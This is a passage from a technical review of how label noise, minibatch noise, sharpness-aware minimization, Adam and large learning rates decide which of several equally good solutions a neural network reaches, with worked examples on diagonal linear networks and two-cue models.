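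αⱼ = α exp(−2ηhⱼ ∫L dt).

The integral adds up the training loss over the whole run, so it is larger when the loss falls slowly. A larger integral has the same effect as smaller initial weights, which is to make the solution sparser. The integral also depends on the random order of the examples, so two runs from the same initial weights can reach different solutions.

Pesme and colleagues tested this with 40 examples and 100 features, five of which mattered. SGD generalized better than gradient descent. They then computed αⱼ from one SGD run and started gradient descent from those values. Gradient descent reached the same solution as that SGD run. They expect no such benefit for very large initial weights, because the loss integral appears to go to zero.

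Their formula also shows where the weights hⱼ in the lasso penalty come from. When the αⱼ are small, gradient descent approximately minimizes Σⱼ ln(1/αⱼ)|βⱼ|, and SGD adds 2ηhⱼ∫L dt to each ln(1/αⱼ). Label noise in effect adds a constant to L, so the integral keeps growing until the terms with hⱼ dominate. With clean labels the integral stays finite, and the initial weights still influence the result. But too much label noise can slow training or keep it from converging.

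### Networks in which units share the work

In a network with hidden units, low sharpness can favor solutions in which all the units contribute to the output. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose output is the sum of m hidden units, Σⱼ φ(zᵢⱼ), where zᵢⱼ is the input that unit j receives on example i. For training inputs of unit length, the trace is proportional to Σᵢⱼ φ′(zᵢⱼ)², and a perfect fit requires Σⱼ φ(zᵢⱼ) = yᵢ for every example.

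At the minimum of this constrained problem, φ″(zᵢⱼ) must have the same value for every unit j. If φ″ always increases, as it does for φ(z) = z³ + z, all the units must therefore receive the same input. With two units and a label of 2, the sum of squares is about 11.5 when the units contribute equally and 17 when one unit produces the whole output.

In the flattest network, all units compute the same thing on the training data, so the feature matrix has rank one. The network is simple in that sense but not sparse, since every unit remains active. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that, under some further conditions on φ, training with label noise and a small enough learning rate reaches this minimum from any initial weights. The proof also requires linearly independent training inputs, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. When they used more examples than that, the units gathered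 into a few clusters instead of one.

Something similar happens in the two-layer linear networks of Zhang and colleagues, where the incoming weights first shrink. Once all the weights are small, the incoming weights of every unit turn toward the direction of the true linear function and then grow until the network fits the data. The proof for this later phase uses gradient descent without noise and assumes far more examples than input dimensions, so that only one linear function fits the data. The units' weights become simpler, but every solution that fits the data computes the same function, so this is a symmetry tie.

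Results from a larger network are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues removed the same share of weights from ResNet-18 classifiers trained with and without label noise, and those trained with label noise kept higher accuracy. However, this does not show that they used fewer features of the images.

Label noise can also stop a network from memorizing individual examples. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, built inputs from two patches. One contained a fixed signal multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), and the other contained random values that differed for every example. A network could fit the training set by learning the signal or by memorizing the random patches.

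When the signal was weak, gradient descent reached a training loss as low as desired, but its test error stayed at or above 24%. With label noise, the test error fell to nearly zero when the input dimension was large compared with the square of the number of examples. Each time the noise flips an example's label, it weakens the network's memory of that example, which keeps the memory from growing. The network's learning of the signal keeps growing because all the examples share the signal, so a few flips have little effect on it.

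In a simulation with 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and a 10% flip probability, the training loss oscillated around 0.5 while test accuracy kept rising. The benefit therefore came from preventing a perfect fit, not from drifting among perfect fits. The proof by Huang and colleagues covers only a two-layer network with a particular activation function. In their setting, label noise favors whatever the examples have in common, which could include a spurious cue.

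### How noise can remove or merge units

The random multiplications that shrink unneeded weights in a diagonal network can also occur in ordinary networks. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) considers a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. If its activation function maps zero to zero, the gradient for those weights is zero on every batch, so they stay at zero. Likewise, two units in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates and stay identical.

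Close to such a state, the noise is proportional to the distance from it. Call this distance θ, and let c be the curvature of the loss at θ = 0. If the gradient of a single example has standard deviation sθ, the logarithm of θ changes at an average rate of −(c + ηs²/2B). The state therefore attracts the weights if

c + ηs²/(2B) > 0.

When c is positive, the loss itself pulls θ toward zero. But strong enough noise can keep θ there even when c is negative, that is, even when a larger θ would lower the training loss. Collapse can therefore make the fit worse, unlike drift along a manifold of perfect fits. For a single unit trained with label noise, Chen and colleagues showed that collapse occurs when the noise is strong compared with the correlation between input and label. Their condition for many weights is sufficient but not necessary, and they derived it for a continuous-time model of SGD.

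The researchers looked for collapse in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, after replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function. Several layers contained large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. They then counted independent units, leaving out those whose weights had nearly vanished and counting each group of nearly identical units as one. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent units fell sharply where the number of units per layer doubles from 256 to 512, which suggests that many of the extra units were redundant.

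The effect of batch size was less clear. The condition depends on η/B, so smaller batches should have much the same effect as higher learning rates, but the number of independent units changed in complicated ways as batch size varied. The collapse described by the theory may therefore only partly explain the clusters. A network with few independent units also doesn't necessarily rely on few input features, since one unit can combine many of them.

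A linear network learns a target matrix as a set of separate components, called modes, and noise removes a mode only if the mode is weak enough compared with the noise. In a two-layer model, Chen and colleagues found that noise of amplitude ζ keeps the network from learning any mode weaker than ηζ²/2. Losing these modes can help when they mostly reflect errors in the training data.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that noise had much less influence. SGD learned the modes from strongest to weakest, as gradient descent does, and the noise mainly changed how long each one took. Each mode ended at its true strength without label noise, and fluctuated around a slightly higher value with it. The learning rates were small, so noise was unlikely to overwhelm any but the weakest modes. Training also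 drew new examples at every step, so the data completely determined the target and no sparser solution fitted equally well.

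## If two cues predict the label equally well, does the drift choose between them?

Label noise can favor one of two equally predictive cues only if the solutions that use them differ in sharpness. If the cues are identical on the training data, the choice usually depends on the initial weights. If one cue has smaller values than the other, label noise slowly moves a simple model toward the cue with smaller values, regardless of which one the designer intended the model to use. This preference can disappear in a fully connected network.

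### Two identical cues

The smallest model that shows this predicts

f = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂,

where x₂ = cx₁ on every training example. (The calculation is this reference's own and not a published result, although several published analyses cover parts of it.) The first cue is always 1 or −1, the label equals x₁, and each label receives fresh noise of variance σ² at every step. The fit is perfect when

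u₁² + cu₂² = 1,

and the two terms on the left are the cues' shares of the prediction. These solutions form a connected tie.

Let r be the average over the batch of x₁ times the prediction error. One step changes the weights to

u₁′ = u₁(1 − 2ηr) and u₂′ = u₂(1 − 2ηcr).

If c = 1, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed regardless of label noise or step size. A run that starts at u₁ = 0.02 and u₂ = 0.01 must end with the first cue supplying 80% of the prediction and the second 20%. The Hessian trace, 4(u₁² + u₂²), is 4 at every perfect fit, so there is no perfect fit with a lower trace for the drift to move toward.

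The split still varies from run to run, but all of that variation comes from the initial weights and none from the training noise. If both initial weights are drawn from the same normal distribution around zero, one cue ends up with more than 90% of the prediction in about 41% of runs, and the split falls between 40% and 60% in only about 13%.

A more general formula leads to the same conclusion. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) extends Pesme and colleagues' earlier result, that noise acts like smaller initial weights, to any batch size and any step sizes with which training converges. The size of this effect depends on the squared gradients. Identical cues have identical gradients, so the effect is the same for both and the original ratio does not change.

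If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training input, the difference between their weights never changes in the linear two-cue model. The same is true for each hidden unit in the first layer of a much larger network, if that layer is fully connected. The gradient for the unit's incoming weights is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights on x₁ and x₂ receive the same gradient. This holds for any loss, any number of later layers and any amount of label noise. It also holds with momentum and Adam, because two weights with the same history of gradients take the same steps.

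The later layers do change, and they determine how much each hidden unit counts. Label noise could therefore still affect how strongly the network reacts when the cues disagree. But it cannot favor one cue on average, because swapping the cues turns any set of initial weights into another that is equally likely.

Weight decay can break the tie. It shrinks the difference between a unit's two incoming weights, and no gradient restores that difference, so the network gradually comes to use both cues equally. In the two-weight model above, however, weight decay multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Adding independent noise to the inputs also breaks the tie, because averaging two noisy copies of a cue predicts the label better than relying on one.

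### When one cue is weaker

If c is below 1, the trace at a perfect fit is

4(u₁² + c²u₂²).

This equals 4 when the model uses only the stronger cue and 4c when it uses only the weaker one. As in the earlier lasso example, label noise therefore moves the model toward the weaker cue, even though that cue needs a larger coefficient.

In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) proved a matching result for the same kind of model with one training example and any number of positive inputs. The perfect fit with the smallest weights uses only the largest input, and the one with the smallest top Hessian eigenvalue uses only the smallest input. Inputs that tie for largest or smallest can contribute to the prediction in any proportion. In the two-cue model, the Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue at a perfect fit, so its trace equals its top eigenvalue.

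The flattest solution does not always generalize best. When Matveev and colleagues assumed a target that depends equally on all the inputs, the flattest solution had a higher expected error on new data than the solution with the smallest weights. Some solutions between the two had a lower expected error than either.

Training from small weights initially has the opposite bias. While the predictions are too small, r is negative on average, and u₁ grows by a larger factor at each step than u₂. The model therefore learns the stronger cue first, as the deep linear networks of Corlouer and colleagues learned their strongest modes first.

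One quantity describes both this early preference and its later reversal. For positive weights, let

Q = log u₂ − c log u₁.

Expanding the logarithms shows that in one step

- log u₁ changes by −2ηr − 2η²r² + …
- log u₂ changes by −2ηcr − 2η²c²r² + …

In Q the terms proportional to r cancel, and what remains is

change in Q = 2η²c(1 − c)r² + …

This is positive whether r is positive or negative. By Bernoulli's inequality, Q cannot fall at any step where 2ηr is below 1, so the result does not depend on the approximation.

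At a small learning rate, Q hardly changes while the model is first fitting the data. Suppose both weights start at 0.01 and c = ½. By the time u₁ is close to 1, u₂ has only reached about 0.1, and the weaker cue supplies 0.5% of the prediction. With clean labels r would now go to zero and the split would stay there. With label noise, r² continues to average about σ²/B, so Q keeps rising. While u₂ is small, u₁ stays close to 1, and u₂ grows on average by a factor of about

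1 + 2η²σ²c(1 − c)/B

per step. This is the same rate as the general drift formula gives. It is highest at c = ½ and falls to zero as the cues become identical.

The table shows the results for η = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and B = 1, with both weights starting at 0.01.

| Relative strength c | Weaker cue's share after early learning | Steps until its share is 50% | Steps until its share is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
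| 0.1 | 0.003% | 1.1 million | 1.2 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 110,000 | 570,000 |
| 0.99 | 48% | 96,000 | 4.7 million |
| 1 | 50% | already there | never |

For every c below 1, the drift reverses the early choice. Runs with different noise reverse at nearly the same step, because the noise pushes Q upward whether it is positive or negative. Different initial weights change when the reversal happens but not which cue the model ends up using. In this model, label noise therefore makes the outcome more predictable by removing differences that initialization created.

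The only exception is a weight that is exactly zero. If u₂ = 0, every update multiplies it by some factor, so it stays at zero and the model can never begin to use the weaker cue. Li and colleagues excluded such starts from their guarantee for sparse linear models. In those models, the drift can stop only where some weights are zero.

### A fully connected layer removes the preference

The reversal requires each cue to have its own weight. In a fully connected network trained on the same data, every input is a multiple of (1, c), so every update to the first layer lies along that direction. The first layer's weights along the perpendicular direction, (c, −1), keep their initial values even when c is well below 1.

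Consider a two-layer linear network with first-layer weights W and output weights a. At a perfect fit its Hessian trace, for an input x = (1, c), is

‖Wx‖² + ‖a‖²‖x‖².

The trace depends on W only through Wx, so the frozen part of W does not affect it. Label noise shrinks the incoming weights in the networks of Zhang and colleagues, but their proof assumes random inputs that vary in every direction. With tied cues, the noise can shrink only the part of the weights that affects Wx.

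If the initial weights are small, the network's final coefficients are close to (1, c)/(1 + c²). For c = ½ these are 0.8 and 0.4, so the stronger cue supplies 80% of the prediction and the weaker one 20%. Label noise does not change this split. Larger initial weights shift it by a different random amount in each run.

The diagonal model and the fully connected network can represent the same linear functions, and both fit the data perfectly. But under label noise, the diagonal model's predictions eventually depend only on the weaker cue, while the fully connected network's still depend mostly on the stronger one. We therefore can't infer from a result about diagonal networks which cue an ordinary network would use.

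### Products of more than two weights

If each coefficient is a product of D equal weights, βⱼ = uⱼᴰ, the earlier trace formula gives two identical cues a penalty proportional to

β₁^(2−2/D) + β₂^(2−2/D).

At D = 2 the sum is always 1. At D = 3 it is 1 if one cue supplies the whole prediction but about 0.79 if the two share it equally. So at D = 3, label noise does affect identical cues, and it favors an equal split.

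Early learning has the opposite effect, turning a modest difference between the initial weights into a near-total preference for one cue. When a model with D = 3 trains from small weights, 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ stays nearly constant. If u₁ starts at 0.02 and u₂ at 0.01, this quantity is 50. By the time u₁ is close to 1, u₂ is still only about 0.02, and the second cue supplies less than 0.001% of the prediction.

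Label noise then reduces the difference by about 9η²σ²(u₁ − u₂)/B per step. With the table's settings, the second cue's share takes about 250,000 steps to reach 40%. This can take much longer if the initial weights are smaller, because the time grows in proportion to 1/u₂. At D = 2, it grows only with the logarithm of 1/u₂.

With unequal cues and D above 2, the flattest solution uses both, as in the earlier example with cubed weights. The weaker cue's share is c^(−2/(D−2)) times the stronger one's. For c = ½, this factor is 4 at D = 3 and 2 at D = 4. If the cues differ in strength by only 1%, the weaker cue's share at D = 3 is 50.5%. At D = 2, the same 1% difference would eventually bring its share to 100%.

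### Other ways of lowering sharpness

Different measures of sharpness can favor different cues. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) gives an example with two training inputs, (√2, 0, 1) and (0, √2, 1), both labeled B. A model can fit both with the third feature alone, or it can use the first feature for one input and the second for the other.

In Sanyal and colleagues' network, where βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, the solution with the single shared feature has a top eigenvalue of 2B at its flattest, compared with √2·B for the solution with two features. But the shared-feature solution has the smaller trace, 2B compared with 2√2·B, because the two-feature solution has two equally curved directions. Label noise with small steps lowers the trace, so it would favor the shared feature, while a method that penalized only the top eigenvalue would favor the other two. Sanyal and colleagues trained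 the network with full-batch gradient descent and clean labels, and it ended closer to the shared feature at a learning rate of 0.3 than at 0.4, where training oscillated.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is designed to find flat solutions. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) studied SAM on a classification task with a single example whose features have different strengths, such as (1, 2). They used diagonal networks and a loss that keeps falling as the coefficients grow, so there is no set of perfect fits to drift along.

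With two layers, gradient descent always came to rely on the strongest feature. Under the usual form of SAM, the coefficient of a feature with strength μⱼ grows at a relative rate proportional to

μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/n),

where n is small when the weights are small. Early in training this can favor weaker features, and stronger ones take over as the weights grow. The order is the reverse of that under label noise, where the stronger cue comes first. If the initial weights are too small, SAM shrinks all the coefficients to zero and the network learns nothing. The formula also implies that two equally strong features grow at the same rate, so SAM of this kind preserves their initial ratio, as label noise does.

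A second form of SAM moves every weight by the same amount ρ, and its outcome depends more on initialization. In a two-layer network, a feature is lost if its weights start below ρ. The network can therefore settle permanently on a weaker feature if that feature's weights start above ρ and the stronger feature's do not.

Moon and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and mapped which parts of an image most affected the output. Networks trained with gradient descent relied mostly on the digit's main strokes, whereas those trained with the usual form of SAM relied relatively more on faint and background pixels. This resembles the preference for weak features in the theory, but such maps do not show which cue a network would use if two cues disagreed. The experiment also did not test a tie, because the strokes and the background did not predict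 the label equally well.

### Cues in different pixels or words

In a real image, two cues normally occupy different pixels instead of being two numbers of different size. If two fixed pixel patterns always appear together, a fully connected first layer receives only their sum, so the argument about frozen weights still applies. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image and may receive the two patterns in separate patches. If it does, its updates contain each pattern separately, so it can learn one faster than the other, and label noise can act on them differently.

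Shapes and colors also vary in position, size and shade from one photograph to the next. This variation affects more directions in the first layer's weights, so fewer of them stay frozen. It can also make one cue harder to extract, so the network needs more units or layers to use it. The number of weights the network uses for each cue can then affect the curvature as much as the cue's brightness does.

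Language models store a separate vector of parameters, called an embedding, for each word or part of a word. If a model averages the embeddings in a sentence, two words that always occur together receive identical updates, and the difference between their embeddings never changes. Attention layers weight words differently depending on their embeddings and positions, so the two words generally receive different updates, and the argument for identical cues no longer holds.

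In all these cases, the drift depends on how sensitive the outputs on the training examples are to the weights behind each cue. In the two-cue model, scaling the weaker cue up by 1/c therefore makes the cues equal and removes the preference, and scaling it up further reverses the preference. Whether a cue is core or spurious depends on examples outside the training set, so it doesn't affect the drift. For example, label noise would move this model toward a faint watermark as readily as toward a faint but reliable sign of disease.

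## Does ordinary minibatch noise have the same effect?

Minibatch noise can move the weights as label noise does, but it disappears at a perfect fit, where every example's gradient is zero. SGD then stops wherever it is on the minimizer manifold.

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) showed in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that an SGD step on one random example equals a full-batch step with a certain random change to the labels. This change has mean zero and variance proportional to the training loss L. If the errors on different examples are similar in size, it disturbs the weights about as much as label noise of variance 2L would at a batch size of 1. At a loss of 0.125, this is about the same as label noise with σ = 0.5, and at a loss of one in a million there is almost no noise.

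The drift fades as the loss falls. If the two-weight model trains on clean labels with η = 0.01, an initial error of 1 and a curvature of about 2, the imbalance between the weights shrinks by only about 0.25% in total, however long training continues. Label noise would keep shrinking it.

### When the noise persists

Minibatch noise persists if the network cannot fit all the labels. Suppose the two-weight model has two training examples with the same input, x = 1, but with labels 1.5 and 0.5. The best prediction is 1, which leaves an error of +0.5 or −0.5, depending on which example SGD draws. This is exactly label noise with σ = 0.5. Fixed errors in the labels can therefore act like label noise that is redrawn at every step, as long as the network cannot memorize them.

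The same holds for tied cues. In the two-cue model, label noise moved the weights toward the weaker cue because each step raised Q in proportion to r². Anything else that keeps r away from zero has the same effect. If half the labels were ½ too high and half ½ too low, minibatch noise would make the weaker cue overtake the stronger one after about as many steps as the table gives for label noise.

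There can also be too much training data for a model to fit perfectly. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that perfect fits are irrelevant for large language models, because the available text far exceeds the size of the largest models. Many sentences also allow several plausible next words, so even an ideal model would still make errors.

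Even persistent noise moves the weights toward flatter solutions only if the loss rises steeply enough in some direction. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* describes experiments on toy landscapes with two weights and noisy labels, where the loss was lowest along a line and flattest at one point on it. When the loss rose quadratically away from the line, the noise kept pushing the weights off it, and the gradient brought them back a little closer to the flattest point each time. When the loss rose so gently that the Hessian on the line was zero in every direction, the noise vanished there too, and runs got stuck near wherever they first approached the line.

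### Large steps that keep the loss from falling

A large learning rate can also prevent the noise from dying out. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent converges if η is below 2 divided by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, and diverges if η is above it. On other losses, gradient descent may do neither. Suppose a model predicts θ²x and must fit the label 1 at x = 1. With the loss ¼(θ² − 1)² and η = 1.2, θ ends up alternating between about 0.73 and 1.14, although θ = 1 would fit perfectly.

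Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that SGD does something similar in this model when the inputs vary. For a range of step sizes, the loss stays between two positive levels forever, and θ eventually jumps across 1 at every step. Because the errors never vanish, the minibatch noise persists. They conjecture that SGD in this phase behaves like full-batch gradient descent with constant label noise. If so, the noise in a diagonal linear network would shrink the unneeded coefficients while the loss seems to have stopped improving. Lowering the learning rate later would let the network fit the data with the remaining coefficients.

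One experiment trained a diagonal network to recover 200 coefficients, 20 of them nonzero, from 80 examples. The longer SGD ran at a large learning rate before the rate was cut, the sparser the solution and the lower the test loss. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not generally find the sparsest solution, so the noise mattered as well as the step size.

They also repeated the 12-point curve-fitting task of Blanc and colleagues without label noise. The learning rate rose steadily and then dropped, and a ReLU network learned a much simpler curve when the rise took half of training than when it took 2%. At even larger learning rates the network could no longer fit all the points, so the bias toward simple functions can become too strong.

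The closest test of selection among equally good solutions trained three-layer ReLU networks on 50 examples. All runs reached the same training loss, about 0.001, but those that spent longer at a large learning rate had lower test loss.

For image classifiers, the researchers measured the share of a layer's units that respond to a typical input, counting units with nearly identical responses as one. Near the output of a DenseNet, a deep convolutional network, this share was typically 50–60% after training with small steps and 10–20% after training with large ones. In one setting, test error on CIFAR-100 was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. The researchers leave open whether the sparser features caused the lower error. In related experiments, small steps also left the early and middle layers close to their random initial weights, so the differences may partly reflect that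 the networks trained with small steps hardly learned features.

### What persistent noise penalizes

A single formula describes the preference of SGD at small learning rates. An SGD step goes straight in the direction of the batch gradient, whereas gradient flow, which moves downhill in infinitely small steps, curves as the slope changes. Over a time η, gradient flow on a loss ℓ moves the weights by approximately

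−η∇ℓ + ½η²H∇ℓ,

while the straight step moves them by −η∇ℓ. Adding (η/4)‖∇ℓ‖² to the loss makes the two agree, because the gradient of this term is ½ηH∇ℓ, which cancels the difference. Averaging over batches gives the modified loss

L + (η/4) E‖∇L_batch‖².

SGD with small steps therefore behaves roughly like gradient flow with a penalty on the size of the batch gradients. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate after 100 epochs. The gradients then grew, as one would expect if the large learning rate had been penalizing them. Corlouer and colleagues point to earlier work in which full-batch gradient descent with an explicit penalty of this kind performed as well as SGD.

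The average squared batch gradient has two parts:

E‖∇L_batch‖² = ‖∇L‖² + tr Σ/B,

where Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The first part is zero at every minimum, so at this order full-batch gradient descent has no reason to prefer one minimum to another. The second part comes from the noise. With even label noise at a perfect fit, tr Σ equals σ² tr H, and the penalty becomes (ησ²/4B) tr H, the same as the regularizer of Damian and colleagues for small steps. If the network fits every example and the labels are clean, tr Σ is zero on the whole manifold and the penalty selects nothing.

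### One resting point on each symmetry tie

The penalty usually differs between weight settings that compute the same function. Multiplying the incoming weights of a ReLU unit by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c makes the gradient for the incoming weights c times smaller and the gradient for the outgoing weights c times larger. If G_in and G_out are the average squared batch gradients before this change, the part of the penalty that depends on c is proportional to

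G_in/c² + c²G_out.

This has a single minimum, at c⁴ = G_in/G_out, where both sets of weights receive equally strong gradients. In the two-weight model at (2, ½), the average squared gradient for u is 1/16 of that for v. The minimum is therefore at c = ½, which gives (1, 1), the same point that label noise leads to.

Ziyin and colleagues proved a general version of this for a continuous-time model of SGD. For a broad class of continuous symmetries, each set of equivalent weight settings has one point where the gradient noise balances, called a noise equilibrium, and the noise moves the weights toward it. Gradient flow never changes quantities such as u² − v², so the initial weights determine which of the equivalent settings it reaches. They don't determine this for SGD if the noise lasts long enough. The equilibrium is no longer unique if the noise is zero, as it is at a perfect fit with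 clean labels.

The balance point can also lie at infinity. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the values inside the network to a standard size, so the loss does not depend on the overall length of certain weight vectors. The gradient is then at right angles to such a vector θ, and each step lengthens it:

‖θ′‖² = ‖θ‖² + η²‖∇L_batch‖².

Without weight decay, these weights keep growing.

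In experiments on matrix factorization, SGD ended where the theory predicted, while gradient descent from the same initial weights ended an order of magnitude away. The two methods also produced very different hidden-layer values in a two-layer tanh network, and only SGD's matched the theory. In principle, gradient descent with finite steps leads to the same kind of balance, but Ziyin and colleagues found that SGD reaches it much more easily.

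This movement doesn't change any predictions, but it can affect the rest of training. In one of the matrix experiments, SGD diverged when it started with a learning rate of 0.008, but not when the rate was raised to 0.008 after 5,000 steps at 0.001. During those steps, the noise had moved the weights to a flatter region.

Noise leaves discrete symmetries intact. *Neural Thermodynamics* proves that any swap, reflection or rotation of the weights that preserves the loss on every example also preserves the penalty. In the two-weight model, noise therefore cannot favor (1, 1) over (−1, −1). If two cues have identical values in training, swapping their weights also leaves the penalty unchanged, so minibatch noise, like label noise, favors neither cue.

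Another theorem in the same paper shows that with both noise and weight decay, the only continuous symmetries that can remain are those that keep the length of the weight vector constant. Noise alone can preserve other symmetries, such as the one along the line of perfect fits in the linear two-cue model, where only weight decay favors the equal split.

### Identical representations in different networks

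A hidden layer's representation of an input is the list of values the layer outputs for that input. Networks that compute the same function can have very different representations, because one layer can distort the values and the next can undo the distortion. Yet separately trained models often represent the same inputs in similar ways. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, large models trained on more and more data will develop nearly the same representations.

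Ziyin, Xu and Chuang proved an extreme version of this for deep linear networks, and *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) sets out the proof step by step. Two networks can differ in depth, width and initial weights. Their inputs can differ by any invertible linear transformation, and fixed invertible layers can surround the trained ones. If both minimize the modified loss in the limit of small η, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and an overall scale.

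The proof begins with the fact that the best fit determines only the product of the weight matrices. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighboring layers leaves that product unchanged. At the penalty's minimum, no such insertion can lower the penalty, so the gradients of the two layers must balance in every direction of the hidden layer between them. The covariance of the hidden values is therefore proportional to the covariance of the gradients that reach them from the output. This proportionality and the product together determine the hidden values up to a rotation and a scale.

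Suppose a two-layer network must copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs, and the label noise has a standard deviation of 4 on the first output and 1 on the second. At the minimum of the modified loss, the hidden layer stretches the first input twice as much as the second. A network that stretched both inputs equally, or the first ten times as much as the second, could copy them just as well.

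Ziyin and Chuang also list ways in which the match can fail:

- Weight decay balances the sizes of the weights instead of the gradients, and the representation then depends on how the inputs are presented.
- Gradient flow preserves differences between the initial weights.
- The two networks may have differently transformed labels, or inputs that contain different extra features.
- One network may stop at a saddle point, where it has learned only part of the target.
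- The matching solution may be too sharp for SGD to remain there at the chosen learning rate.

The proof also requires the remaining errors to be independent of the inputs, which is unlikely in most real tasks.

In an experiment in *Neural Thermodynamics*, two six-layer linear networks trained on differently transformed MNIST images, and every pair of layers became aligned. Networks with tanh units gave a similar result. Ziyin and Chuang cite a much lower alignment for real models, around 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

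All the solutions in this theorem compute the same function, so the theorem describes selection among solutions tied by symmetry. If two cues always agree in training, two networks could give the same output on every training input and still rely on different cues. The first layer's response to a difference between the cues affects neither the loss nor the gradients, so it does not affect the penalty either.

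### When noise leads to a sharper solution

Uneven label noise can lead SGD away from the flattest solution. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* works out exactly what happens in deep linear networks when the noise differs between outputs. The trace sums each output's sensitivity to the weights, while the penalty also multiplies each output's term by the noise in its labels. Making noisy outputs less sensitive and quiet outputs more sensitive can therefore lower the penalty, even if it raises the trace.

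In the copying task, suppose the noise on one output has σ times the standard deviation of the noise on the other. At the minimum of the modified loss, the trace is

√2·√(1 + σ²)·(1 + 1/σ) + 2√2·(1 + σ)/√(1 + σ²).

For σ = 1 the trace is 8, the lowest value any perfect copier can have. It rises to about 19 for σ = 10 and 146 for σ = 100, although solutions with a trace of 8 still exist, and it grows without limit as σ increases. The result does not depend on the initial weights. In this linear model the sharp and flat solutions make identical predictions, so they generalize equally well.

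The researchers tested the theory on three-layer linear networks with noise of standard deviation 10 on one output and 0.1 on the other. SGD made these networks steadily sharper, and switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening. When both outputs had equal noise, the networks reached the flattest solution.

Unequal noise also produced sharper solutions in small fully connected networks, recurrent networks and a simplified transformer. The effect appeared in both regression and classification. In a test on MNIST, the noise was ten times stronger on five of the ten outputs than on the other five.

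These nonlinear tests are harder to interpret. The researchers made the noise unequal by reducing it on only some outputs, which also lowered the total noise. Some of the extra sharpness may therefore come from weaker regularization. In several tests, a network with 4 hidden units was also trained to match one with 100, so there may have been no large set of equally good solutions to choose from.

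The noise could be very unequal in language models, because a word like "the" is often easy to predict and a noun is often hard. The researchers suggest that this may explain why transformers become sharper during training, but they did not test the idea on a language model.

The theorems on representations and sharpness describe the weights that minimize the modified loss when η is very small. They do not follow SGD from its initial weights, so they do not show that SGD reaches those minimizers or how long it would take. The earlier result on noise equilibria describes how the weights move, but in a continuous-time approximation of SGD.

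### Minibatch noise in Adam

Smaller batches simply strengthen the penalty with SGD, but *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) reports that with Adam they can reverse the effect of one of the optimizer's settings. Adam keeps running averages of both each weight's gradient and its squared gradient. The settings β₁ (for the gradient) and β₂ (for its square) determine how slowly old values fade from these averages, and common defaults are 0.9 and 0.999.

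Cattaneo and Shigida replaced this memory of past steps with an approximately equivalent correction to the current step. With full batches, the correction acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, with a coefficient proportional to

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂).

At the default settings, the coefficient is 9 − 999 = −990. Because it is negative, the correction pushes training toward larger gradients and therefore greater sharpness, which here means how much the loss can rise when every weight moves by up to a small fixed amount. Minibatch noise adds terms that favor smaller gradients, and these terms grow as the batch shrinks.

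With β₁ fixed at 0.9, a larger β₂ should therefore lead to sharper regions when batches are large and flatter ones when they are small. The switch is predicted at a batch size of about 2 tr Σ/‖∇L‖². SGD with momentum has no such conflict, because the memory and the noise both lead to flatter regions.

To test this, Cattaneo and Shigida trained a small transformer on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, long enough for it to begin overfitting. With small batches, a larger β₂ mostly improved the model's best predictions on held-out text, but with large batches it made them worse. They then trained a language model with 280 million parameters on about 25 billion tokens (words or parts of words) without repeating any data. They again found opposite trends at a small and a large batch size, though they tried only one peak learning rate.

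This result concerns the path of training more than the choice among equally good solutions. The full gradient is zero at any exact minimum, so a penalty on its size cannot distinguish one minimum from another. The approximation is also accurate only for a number of steps proportional to 1/η, while drifting a fixed distance along a manifold takes about 1/η² steps.

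## Can a large learning rate select a solution without any noise?

A large learning rate η can rule out some solutions even when training has no randomness. Full-batch gradient descent cannot settle where the sharpness, here meaning the largest Hessian eigenvalue, is above 2/η. Near such a point the weights oscillate, and the oscillation moves them toward lower sharpness. But many solutions usually have sharpness below this limit, and the initial weights still determine which one training reaches.

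### The limit at 2/η

Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum, along a direction of curvature λ, by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the displacement changes sign at every step but still shrinks. If ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. With curvatures of 20 and 1, for example, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the two displacements by −0.8 and 0.91, and both shrink. A learning rate of 0.11 multiplies the first by −1.2, so training diverges in that direction.

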